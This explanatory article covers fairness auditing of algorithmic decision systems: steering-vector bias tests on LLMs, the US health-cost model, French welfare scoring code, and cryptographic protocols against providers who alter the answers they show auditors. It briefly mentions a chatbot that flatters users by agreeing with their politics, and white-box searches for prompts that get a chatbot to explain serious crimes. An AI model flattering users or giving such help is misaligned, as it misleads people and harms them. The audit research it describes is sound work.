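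Wary of a wider exception, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the "strictly necessary" test. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists the processing of sensitive data in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

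### Fewer queries, or none

An auditor without past decisions can submit test cases to the model, but may have to pay for each query or stay within a limit. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer queries. A program trains two stand-in models that match the answers received so far, one with the largest disparity consistent with those answers and one with the smallest. It then queries the real model on the cases where the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the two disparities are close together.

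The researchers tested their method on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They measured the difference between groups in how well the detector ranked hateful comments above harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, while a sample balanced across groups needed 5,956, with a 95% range from 1,268 to 7,652. For an error of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452. The saving was small on a commercial language model that matched biographies to professions, where the method needed 148 queries instead of 212 to reach an error of 0.05.

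The method reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs a large collection of cases with group labels and correct answers. The cases must also resemble the people the system is used on, or the audit can be badly wrong. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was 1 percentage point. When they tested the same model on people from other American states, their estimate of the gap was off by 13 points on average.

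One proposal is for the company to run the model on its own records and release a privacy-protected copy, so that the auditor has data on the right population and doesn't need to query the model. The company can protect the records by changing some entries at random. Suppose the lender reverses each decision in the file with a probability of one in four. No single entry is then reliable evidence of what happened to an applicant. The approval rates become 55% and 45%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 10. An auditor who knows the probability can double the measured gap to recover the 20 points, but this also doubles the margin of error, from 6 points to about 12.

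The other way is to release synthetic records, which Zaccour's team found very misleading. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use different generators, configured to preserve the relationships between group, decision and true outcome. This should protect the disparity the auditor asked about, but a disparity that nobody specified could still disappear. The auditor also has to trust the company to prepare the file honestly.

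Companies may fear that repeated queries will reveal their model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) address this by learning only how the model treats one group compared with another. Their method estimates the largest gap between any two groups and identifies the kinds of people for whom it is greatest. In the lender's case, the auditor would learn which applicants' results depend on the postcode, but not why the lender had included postcodes.

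### Cause, justification and alternatives

With individual records, an auditor can test some explanations for a disparity by comparing similar people. In an example from Weerts, an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 33% of female applicants. Among applicants with little work experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women. Among those with a lot of experience, it selects 80% of both. Most of the overall gap is therefore associated with differences in experience. Whether the employer may give experience so much weight is a separate legal question.

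The Institute ran a rough test of this kind by comparing parents who used the same type of childcare, parents of the same sex, and parents with similar numbers of children. People of foreign descent were more likely to face checks in every comparison, so these factors did not explain the disparity. But the Institute could only test explanations it had data for.

If an auditor compares the invented lender's applicants within each half of the city, the gap between the two groups disappears. The lender approves about two thirds of both groups in the north and about one third of both in the south. This suggests that the decisions depend on something connected with where people live, but it does not show that the model uses postcodes. A bonus for customers of a bank with only northern branches would produce almost the same decisions.

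The records can also contain bias that an auditor can't find by comparing them with one another. Weerts describes an American health model that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on patients of colour than on equally ill white patients, so the model gave patients of colour lower scores. To find this bias, someone had to know what the recorded outcome measured and compare it with a better measure of illness.

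The Institute did not investigate what had caused the disparities in the childcare checks, and it left open whether individual parents had suffered direct as well as indirect discrimination. The evidence that the risk model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality came from a separate investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The Institute left it to the tax authority to prove that its methods served a legitimate aim and that less discriminatory criteria would not have worked. The Institute could not tell from its own tables whether a model that did not use nationality would have caught as much fraud, because it had neither the model's inputs nor a way to run a different version.

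## What does access to code, weights and development records add?

Access to a model's internals and to the records of its development can help explain a disparity like the one in the Dutch childcare checks, and test whether a different model would work just as well. Auditors disagree about whether a bias audit has to do either.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues make five claims against relying on black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

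| Casper and colleagues on black-box access | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can test every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated actual people. |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter on the model's output. | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong. Finding out where is a job for the people who fix it. |
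| A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong about what caused a decision. | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and auditors should test for harm instead. |
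| Black-box tests give little help with fixing a problem. | True, but an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest. |

The two sides disagree partly because they assume different levels of access. Casper and colleagues have in mind an auditor who can only submit queries, while O'Neil also has records of past decisions. Her method works only if the company hands over those records or a regulator forces it to.

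Much of the case for white-box access also concerns risks other than bias. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would make a model fail, or retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has dangerous abilities that its developer tried to remove. These techniques look for worst cases, which matter even if only one prompt in a million gets a chatbot to explain how to commit a serious crime. A parity gap is an average over ordinary applicants, so one odd case in a million barely changes it. For measuring a gap, O'Neil's historical data are better evidence than a search for rare failures.

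O'Neil's reply on misleading tests is weaker. Suppose the invented lender has so far worked only in a city where both groups are spread evenly between north and south. Its records would show no gap between the groups, however many tests she ran. If the lender then used the same formula in a city where group B lives mostly in the south, a gap would appear, and an auditor who had read the formula could have predicted it.

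The auditor could also have found the northern bonus by submitting the same applicant with two postcodes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists this ability to look ahead as an advantage of black-box access. With three inputs, the auditor would soon try the postcode, but she could easily miss the inputs that matter if there were hundreds working in combination.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal data whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model's answers are unlikely to depend on the user's politics. The same reasoning applies to protected groups, but few decision models would pass such a test. The lender's model would fail, because postcode alone predicts an applicant's group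 correctly 80% of the time.

O'Neil accepts most of what Casper and colleagues say about black-box methods when it comes to causes and remedies, but replies that these matters aren't an auditor's job. A court, however, may have to decide why a lender used postcodes or whether it could have managed without them, and her kind of audit would not give the court that evidence.

### Changing gender inside a language model

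Casper and colleagues describe what white-box audits could do but do not give a method for testing bias. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) developed one for language models in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers to produce an answer. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Researchers call this direction a steering vector because adding it to the activations shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept.

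To find a gender vector for each model, the team used sentences by ChatGPT that reflect gender stereotypes. A program compared the activations for feminine and masculine sentences, giving more weight to those the model associated more strongly with one gender. The team then took test cases with no stated gender and changed their activations:

new activations = old activations − existing gender signal + λ × v

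Here v is the steering vector, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The rest of the model turns the new activations into a decision. The bias score is the slope of a line fitted to the results, so a score near zero means the decision hardly depends on gender. The team measured racial bias in the same way, with a vector based on differences between African American and mainstream white English.

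The researchers tested three general models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and three models adapted for law, finance or medicine. All are small by 2026 standards. The four simulated tasks were rating loan applicants, admitting students, answering medical exam questions, and convicting and sentencing defendants based on a single utterance. For comparison, they also ran black-box tests that changed the text, for example by replacing "male" with "female".

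Both methods found little bias in most models on admissions and medicine, which suggests that steering doesn't always produce signs of bias. The results differed for credit scoring, where the models rated 1,000 real applicant profiles from a German dataset as good or bad risks. In the table, a negative score means a model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks, so most of the bias was against men.

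| Model | Changing gender words | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (finance) | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The last column comes from a second test, which the team ran to check whether steering had found a bias that could affect real decisions. They removed the gender words and gave the applicants first names from American birth records. With strongly gendered names, Llama's bias was about six times as large as in the test with gender words. The finance model's bias in the name test ran in the direction steering had indicated, which was the opposite of the result with gender words.

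The confirmation is only partial. Adding names that were slightly less gendered moved Llama's score closer to zero, from −4.26 to −1.26, and for Qwen, steering revealed no more bias than the gender words did. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because one is a slope and the others are differences between groups.

The names test is a black-box test, so an auditor without the weights could have run it from the start. The steering result was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to keep looking after the obvious test had found almost nothing. Steering also isolated gender better, changing the influence of the most important other inputs by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 for adding names.

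The results for the legal model, Saul-7B, are harder to interpret. When the team changed a defendant's dialect, the conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for African American English. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a score of 19.7, but steering with a vector from a different dataset gave only 4.6. When the text stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants.

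Cyberey and colleagues regard such contradictions between text-based tests as evidence that black-box results are unreliable. But both results could be correct, since a model may respond differently to a dialect and to an explicit statement of race. An auditor would need to know which kind of input the model receives in practice, and the steering score doesn't measure this.

The method also assumes that a single direction can represent a concept, which isn't true of every concept. It doesn't identify the words in an application that trigger the bias. And someone still has to decide how large a score is acceptable.

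Other recent studies of language models' internals have similar limits. In 2025, Chandna and others traced biased behaviour to particular connections inside a model, but Cyberey and colleagues point out that finding biased associations this way doesn't establish that the model's decisions are unfair. In another 2025 study, Nguyen and Tan altered how models represented race, which reduced biased decisions more than rewording the instructions did. However, they found little evidence that a representation identified in one task would work in others.

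### An accurate model with the wrong target

The American health model that underestimated the needs of patients of colour shows the value of outside-the-box access. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose people for a programme that gives extra help to patients with complex needs. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

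At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The model predicted the cost of care without using race, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

The study's best-known finding is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

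To test the effect of changing the target separately, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kind of data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
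| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a large change but much smaller than the one in the simulation.

An auditor with only the original model's weights would probably not have discovered the problem. The weights would have shown how each input affected the score, but the model predicted cost well, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

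The design documents would have been more useful, since the auditor could have learned from a single line that the model predicted cost. O'Neil mentions this case as an example of the harm an audit should detect, and the researchers detected it by comparing scores with illness. But they needed to know the model's target to explain the disparity, and they needed training data to test other targets.

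After those tests, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a possible remedy, a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets help when the target is a poor measure of need. An auditor who wants to compare different inputs also needs the training data, because the final weights cover only the inputs the developer kept.

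### What published code allows

France's national family-benefit fund, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households. Each month a model scores every household between 0 and 1 for its risk of having been overpaid, and staff use the scores to help choose whom to check. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, an earlier version of the model added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into the score.

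In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two old versions of the welfare scoring algorithm in *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*. The versions were used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, and the group had obtained them under freedom-of-information rules, with a few variables hidden. Reading the code was enough to establish that low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum-income benefit, and receiving a disability benefit while working all raised the score.

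The group then invented five households, each with two children, and ran them through the formula. The well-off household scored far lower than those on minimum benefits or with a disabled worker. Single parents also got higher scores, although the code had no variable for single parenthood. One input was the number of months the heads of the household had worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. Women head about 80% of single-parent families, so this input could cause indirect sex discrimination.

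La Quadrature had to make up about thirty facts for each household, and it describes the scores as indicative only. The code could show how the model would score an imagined single mother, but not how many real women had high scores or how often they faced checks. A high score also did not always lead to a check. According to a working group of CNAF's ethics committee, staff using the 2018 version left 37% of files with scores of at least 0.9 unchecked for twelve months.

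CNAF replaced the model in January 2026. It had previously refused to disclose the code in use, but it released the new code on 15 January, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) adds much that an outsider could not have worked out from the formula. It explains that the model looks for overpayments of at least €600 that lasted at least six months, and that CNAF trained it on 12,000 randomly selected files. Random selection matters because training on files that staff already considered suspicious could have reproduced their suspicions.

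CNAF left out sex, nationality and address. French law also restricts discrimination based on economic vulnerability, but CNAF kept information about income and benefits because it considers it necessary for finding overpayments.

The description gives an odds ratio for each factor, and anyone can multiply these to compare two households. For example, one couple might have a partner who does not work, income just above the minimum wage, and €200 to €1,400 a month in benefits, with more than €250 of that from an in-work benefit. A second couple might both work, earn over twice the minimum wage, and get under €200 a month in benefits, without receiving the in-work benefit. If the households are otherwise the same, the version for periods before the fund pre-filled income declarations gives the first couple about 14 times the second couple's odds of a large overpayment.

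This calculation can't reveal a disparity by sex or nationality, because the formula includes neither. CNAF says it checked whether particular populations were over-represented among the highest scores and concluded that its criteria were justified. Its account of the check gives no rates for any group.

CNAF also has an internal study from 2025, which La Quadrature obtained and submitted to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The group says the study acknowledges that the algorithm has discriminatory effects, and its court submission states that the study covers both the 2018 model and the new one (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). CNAF could accept that these effects exist and still argue that they are justified. The study is likely to be more useful than the code in that dispute because it deals with the model's effects on real populations.

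La Quadrature itself warns against debating individual variables, arguing that the fund could replace a sensitive one with an acceptable one and still select the same people, much as Gillis found with credit data. In its view, any model that looks for overpayments will target people on low incomes, because their benefits have the most complicated rules. As in the health-care case, the main choice is what to predict.

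### Which evidence supports which legal claim?

Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois matches each of three sources of algorithmic discrimination to a legal theory, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). The sources are a discriminatory rule someone wrote, a pattern the model learned from skewed data, and a design choice the developer made without testing its effects. The table adds the search for a less discriminatory alternative and the evidence each claim would probably need.

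| Problem | Legal claim | Most useful evidence | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discriminatory rule in the code | Direct discrimination | The code, and documents or messages that explain the rule | Records of why someone chose to reward northern postcodes |
| A pattern learned from skewed data | Indirect discrimination | Decisions with group labels to show the disparity, and training data to trace it | The approval counts, and the loans from which the computer learned the bonus |
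| A design choice nobody tested | Failure to investigate, a theory Eboigbe calls underdeveloped | Internal tests and a record of the options considered | Any test of the postcode's effect on group B |
| A less discriminatory model was available | A reply to the company's justification | Training data, outcomes, group labels and the means to train other models | A score rebuilt without the postcode |

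Code is the best evidence that a rule openly uses a protected trait. When a rule uses a proxy, the reason for choosing it may matter more. La Quadrature suggests that the French fund may have avoided a "single mother" variable because it was politically risky, and used other variables with a similar effect. The code is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a developer who never thought about single mothers. Only internal records or testimony could settle which is true.

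Eboigbe observes that a company's best defence against one claim may be useless or even harmful against another. The invented lender could answer a claim of direct discrimination by saying that a computer chose the postcode's weight and nobody knew its effect on group B. If the law required lenders to investigate such effects, using this defence would come close to admitting a breach. Colorado's abandoned 2024 law would have imposed roughly this duty.

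Where such a duty exists, development records become important evidence. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose a system's objective, which alternatives they considered, and why they thought their measure represented the real goal. Having to justify cost as a measure of need might have led the health-care developer to notice the problem before it scored any patients.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

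As the Bulgarian electricity case showed, a company with a good reason for a practice may still lose if a less harmful practice would have worked. In American employment law, the person bringing a disparate-impact claim generally has to identify the alternative.

With the lender's formula and its applicants' details, an auditor could start looking for an alternative formula with a smaller parity gap. She could remove the postcode and lower the cut-off from 30 to 25. If incomes and payment records are the same in both groups, as assumed earlier, the lender would still approve about 500 people, with about 250 from each group, and the parity gap would disappear.

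The lender could object that the new rule would approve more people who don't repay. To answer, the auditor would need repayment records and would have to retrain the model, since the best weights for income and missed payments may change once the postcode is removed. With only the published formula, she can propose an alternative but can't show that it works as well.

The three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained are the kind of evidence this claim requires, but a court might still have a difficult decision. The model that predicted illness selected more Black patients and covered more chronic conditions, but it was worse at finding expensive patients. Whether it served the same purpose depends on whether the programme was meant to treat illness or save money, and the manufacturer could argue that the programme was meant to do both.

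CNAF plans to compare its model with two simple alternatives: choosing files at random and choosing those with the highest benefits. It says both would lead to more checks on households with no income than the model does, because the model targets people with low and changeable incomes. Its ethics working group has advised that CNAF bears the burden of proving that its models do not discriminate.

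Both alternatives keep the fund's focus on overpayments. CNAF justifies this focus by estimating that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. A claimant might propose a model that also looked for households the fund had underpaid. She would need the 12,000 files, which the published code does not include, to find out whom the model would select and how much money it would recover.

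## How can an auditor check that what it was shown is true?

A company may give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives its customers. Decision files, query results, published code and short summaries of a model mostly come from the company, and an auditor can't tell from any one of them alone whether it matches what customers get. For example, Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a good score, although its assessment had led a phone company to refuse her.

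A mismatch can also be accidental. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and that errors in data Facebook gave researchers undermined published work.

### How few answers make the difference

Suppose an audit passes any model whose parity gap is within a set tolerance. Godinot and colleagues prove that bringing a larger gap within the tolerance takes at least this many changed answers:

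changed answers ≥ (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

If an audit covers 400 people, half from each group, one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap between the two groups' approval rates is one point over the tolerance, changing two answers is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Larger disparities are harder to hide. The invented lender's 20-point gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance by 15 points. The lender would pass an audit of 500 people from each group only if at least 75 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. With 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, 15 wrong answers could be enough.

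### Test cases with known answers

An auditor can include some cases for which it already knows the company's real answer. It might ask recent applicants for their decision letters, then submit the same applicants' details as part of the audit. If an answer doesn't match the letter, something is wrong. The chance of catching a change this way is

chance = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here n is the number of cases in the audit, m is the number of changed answers, k is the number of test cases, and q is the probability that the company can't tell a test case from any other. Each test case misses the problem with probability 1 − q × m/n, and the audit misses it only if all k test cases do.

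With 20 test cases that the company cannot recognise, an auditor has about a 10% chance of noticing a change if 2 answers in 400 are changed, and about a 79% chance if 75 in 1,000 are. This check therefore protects an audit well against a badly wrong result, but poorly when the result is close to the tolerance.

How the auditor chooses the test cases also matters. In the audit with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, 20 test cases chosen at random would include at least one of the 15 changed answers only about 26% of the time. Choosing ten test cases from each group would raise the chance to about 80%, because the 15 changes affect 15% of group B. The chance would be about the same if the changed answers were in group A, because closing the gap there would take 135 changes, which is also 15% of the group.

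Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get the known answers from the company's public service or from crowd workers. Crowd workers can label hateful comments, but they don't know what a particular lender would tell a particular applicant.

### Hiding the audit in a larger pool

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, and had run the same searches to delete those adverts in Japan. Godinot and colleagues use this case to argue that a company should not know which questions an audit will ask. In their protocol, which assumes that a regulator can make the company take part, the audit works like this:

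1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of cases that resembles the company's real customers.
2. The company runs its model on the whole pool. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a string that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and requests those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. The request is encrypted, and the company's computer combines it with the entire table of answers to produce a reply that only the auditor can read.
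4. The auditor uses the digest to check that the answers come from the table the company fixed, then calculates the gap.

The auditor learns no more about the model than it would from an ordinary audit of the same size. Each lookup took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data with a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. With an 8-gibibyte table, it took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation and running the model on the pool.

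Since the company doesn't know the sample, it would have to change answers throughout the pool to be confident of passing. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough:

changes = (gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the pool

margin = √(2 × ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the sample)

The margin allows for random variation in the sample, and δ is the risk of failing that the company accepts. The paper presents this effort as necessary, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient.

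The researchers estimated the benefit by applying their formulas to models trained on credit card, reoffending and hate-speech data. They assumed that a company wanted to hide half of its gap, that the pool was twice as large as the audit sample, and that each test case had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table gives the chance of detection with 50 test cases.

| Data and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden sample |
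|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate-speech result is so low because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool.

The chance of detection often roughly doubles, but this depends on how cautious the company is. The hidden-sample figures assume that, to be safe, the company would remove the entire gap from the pool, compared with half of the gap in an ordinary audit. It would therefore change four times as many answers in a pool twice the size, which doubles the share of answers that are wrong, and detection depends on that share. A company that accepted a higher risk of failing would change a smaller share, and a larger pool would not make those changes easier to catch.

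The company also still knows what is in the pool. Godinot and colleagues consider a stronger design that would run the model directly on encrypted questions, but it would need much more computation. They call their own protocol a proof of concept.

### Reference data the company has not seen

An auditor without any known answers from the company may still know the real outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. It can count how often the company's answers disagree with these outcomes and become suspicious if they disagree too often. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied when this works.

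The check provably gives no protection if the company knows the auditor's reference data and how many errors the auditor will accept. If any set of answers would look both fair and accurate enough, a company with this knowledge can find it. An auditor therefore can't rely on a public benchmark and has to collect its own data and keep it private.

Checking a system's answers against private data helps only under certain conditions. If the real outcomes in the data are the same for both groups, answers with no parity gap fit the data well, so the check cannot detect anything. The check works better when the groups' outcomes differ and accurate models make few mistakes.

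The team tested this on census records from Minnesota, where models predicted who had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. The team set the acceptable error rate at that of the most accurate model it trained. In three of the four settings shown, a company could still hide some disparity from an auditor with 5,000 labelled cases. The exception was smiling, which is so easy to predict that even a few extra errors stood out. Loan repayment is probably more like employment, because honest lenders also make many wrong predictions.

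The check also doesn't reliably distinguish real improvement from manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues observe that the methods for making answers look fair are the same as those for making a model fairer, so a lender that had reduced its gap by giving up some accuracy could look suspicious. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company's answers always fit the reference data.

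None of these checks covers changes made after the audit. A company can pass an honest audit in March and install a different model in April, so the team recommends continuous auditing.

### When an auditor may not be honest

A single auditor rarely has enough realistic cases, but several hospitals, employers or campaign groups might have enough between them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that each organisation query the system separately and share only the number of cases and the number of positive decisions for each of two groups.

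The auditors need to add up these counts, because averaging their separate results can hide a gap. Suppose one auditor tests the invented lender on northern applicants, 90 from group A and 30 from group B. The lender approves 60 from group A and 20 from group B, two thirds of each. Another auditor tests it on southern applicants, 30 from group A and 90 from group B, and the lender approves 10 and 30, one third of each. Neither auditor finds a gap. But in the combined counts, the lender approves 70 of 120 applicants from group A and 50 of 120 from group B, a gap of about 17 points.

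When auditors share counts, the applicants' records stay private, but nobody can check another auditor's numbers. Biswas and colleagues show that a single auditor who sides with the company can make an unfair system appear fair. Ignoring unusual reports is not a good solution, since an honest auditor in the south of the city would have unusual numbers too.

Their method compares each auditor with its own past instead. The audit takes place in rounds, and everyone submits the same number of queries in each round. An honest auditor draws its cases from a fixed collection, so its share of cases from each group and the rate of positive decisions within each group should stay roughly constant. The others measure how far a new report departs from that auditor's earlier ones and give it the weight

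weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

where S is the largest of the three departures, in standard deviations. A report three standard deviations away from an auditor's usual results gets a sixteenth of full weight.

The researchers tested this on two language models used as classifiers. When 23% of the auditors were dishonest, the error in the estimated gap stayed between 2 and 5 points, compared with up to 26 points for standard methods of discounting outliers. Even when 49% were dishonest, the method never passed a model with a large or moderate gap. Models close to the tolerance were again the hardest to judge.

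These results assume that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate. They also assume that the company answers auditors as it answers its customers, so the method can't replace the other checks. The method tests only whether reports are consistent, and consistent reports can still be false.

### Proving something about a secret model

All the checks so far work from a sample of the company's answers. A zero-knowledge proof can cover the model itself. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, so the company doesn't have to show anyone its weights. For the invented lender, the process would have three steps:

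1. **The lender commits to a model.** It publishes a short string calculated from its weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't find different weights that match it.
2. **It proves a property of that model.** The lender might prove that the parity gap for a particular file of applicants is below a limit. The proof covers each decision and the running totals of applicants and approvals in each group. With a real gap of 20 points, the lender could prove that the gap is below 25 points but would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof for 5.
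3. **It proves that its customers' decisions come from the same model.** Otherwise the proof might describe a model that nobody uses.

The obstacle is computing time, because proving that a calculation was done correctly can take thousands of times as much work as doing it. Three systems deal with this in different ways and prove different things.

### FairProof: a certificate for each customer

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate for the decision made about her. The certificate states how much her other data could change, whatever her protected traits, before the decision could change. A larger margin is better. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce on average.

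The networks in the experiments were tiny, with at most ten neurons in their hidden layers. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains that the system must prepare for every possible pattern of active neurons, so the time it needs grows exponentially with network size. Yadav and colleagues also did not implement the first step, the commitment, and left it to existing methods.

A certificate like this would not reveal the invented lender's northern bonus. The lender's formula doesn't use group membership, so changing an applicant's group never changes her result. The certificate would therefore measure only how far she was from the cut-off. Every applicant not exactly at the cut-off could receive a favourable certificate while the parity gap remained 20 points.

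### OATH: checking real decisions

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures gaps between groups and covers all three steps. The company first commits to a model and proves that the model's gap on a set of test data is below a limit. When a customer later asks for a decision, she and the company both sign the exchange, and she sends the auditor a coded fingerprint of it. This takes about 0.23 seconds and doesn't reveal her data to the auditor.

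In the final audit, the company proves that the gap is also below the limit for its real customers. It then proves that the answers in a random sample match the fingerprints and came from the committed model. If an answer doesn't match, the signatures show whether the company or the customer is at fault.

The sample can be small. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH needs about 7,600 proofs for a million decisions. The detection formula gives a random sample of that size a 99.95% chance of catching a company that used another model for one customer in a thousand. If each group had half a million people, those 1,000 decisions could shift the gap between groups by at most 0.2 percentage points.

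Large models take a long time to audit. The audit averages 9.7 seconds per customer decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters, compared with 0.0058 seconds for one with 130 parameters. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for the whole audit of the larger network.

OATH assumes that customers are real and give truthful information, and that none of the parties secretly work together. It also needs each customer's group label. To make a model meet the limit, OATH sets a separate cut-off for each group, which could itself be direct discrimination in lending or hiring.

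### FairZK: a score from the weights

Zhang and colleagues avoid proving individual decisions. Their system, FairZK, calculates a "fairness score" from the model's weights and a few statistics about each group, which could come from a census. For a simple model called logistic regression, the score is

score = ¼ × |sum of (weight × difference between group averages)| + ½ × sum of (|weight| × largest distance from a group average)

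The first part resembles the calculation that traced the invented lender's 6-point score gap to its postcode input. The second part allows for the worst possible spread of people around their group's average.

This is much faster. A laptop took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters, and checking the proof took 16 seconds.

However, an auditor can learn little about the size of the gap from the score. In theory the score is an upper limit on the parity gap, but every score in the experiments was above 1, and the gap can never exceed 1 (100 percentage points). One network that predicted income had a gap of 13.8 points between men and women and a score of 98. Another with the same design had a gap of only 0.7 points but scored 55. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, lower scores went with smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing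 a secret model's score with those of public models of the same design. That might let an auditor rank the models roughly, but not determine whether one meets a 5-point limit.

The speed comparison also leaves out the later check that customers get the committed model. The paper describes this check, but the researchers built only the proof of the score.

| | FairProof | OATH | FairZK |
|---|---|---|---|
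| What it proves | How stable one person's decision is, whatever her protected trait | That the gap between groups is below a limit | A score calculated from weights and group statistics |
| Largest model | 10 hidden neurons | 42.5 million parameters | 47 million parameters |
| Time | About 1.17 minutes per customer (German credit data) | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus an average of 9.7 seconds in the audit for the largest model | 343 seconds, once, for the largest model |
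| Are customers served by the same model? | Proves each decision, but relies on a commitment step it does not implement | Checks a random sample | Describes a check but does not include one |

OATH comes closest to giving an auditor the parity gap among actual customers. A more recent design for bank supervision, *ZK-SR117* (2026), also proves the gap itself. Its test used 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches that each took under four seconds to prove. The result was within 0.29 percentage points of the true figure. The paper also proposes a way to stop a bank from choosing favourable applications for the test, but does not try it out.

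### What a proof leaves open

A proof can be valid and still cover the wrong measure. OATH supports four measures of group fairness, including gaps in approval rates and in error rates. A model can have equal error rates across groups but very unequal approval rates, so someone has to decide which measure the company's proof must cover.

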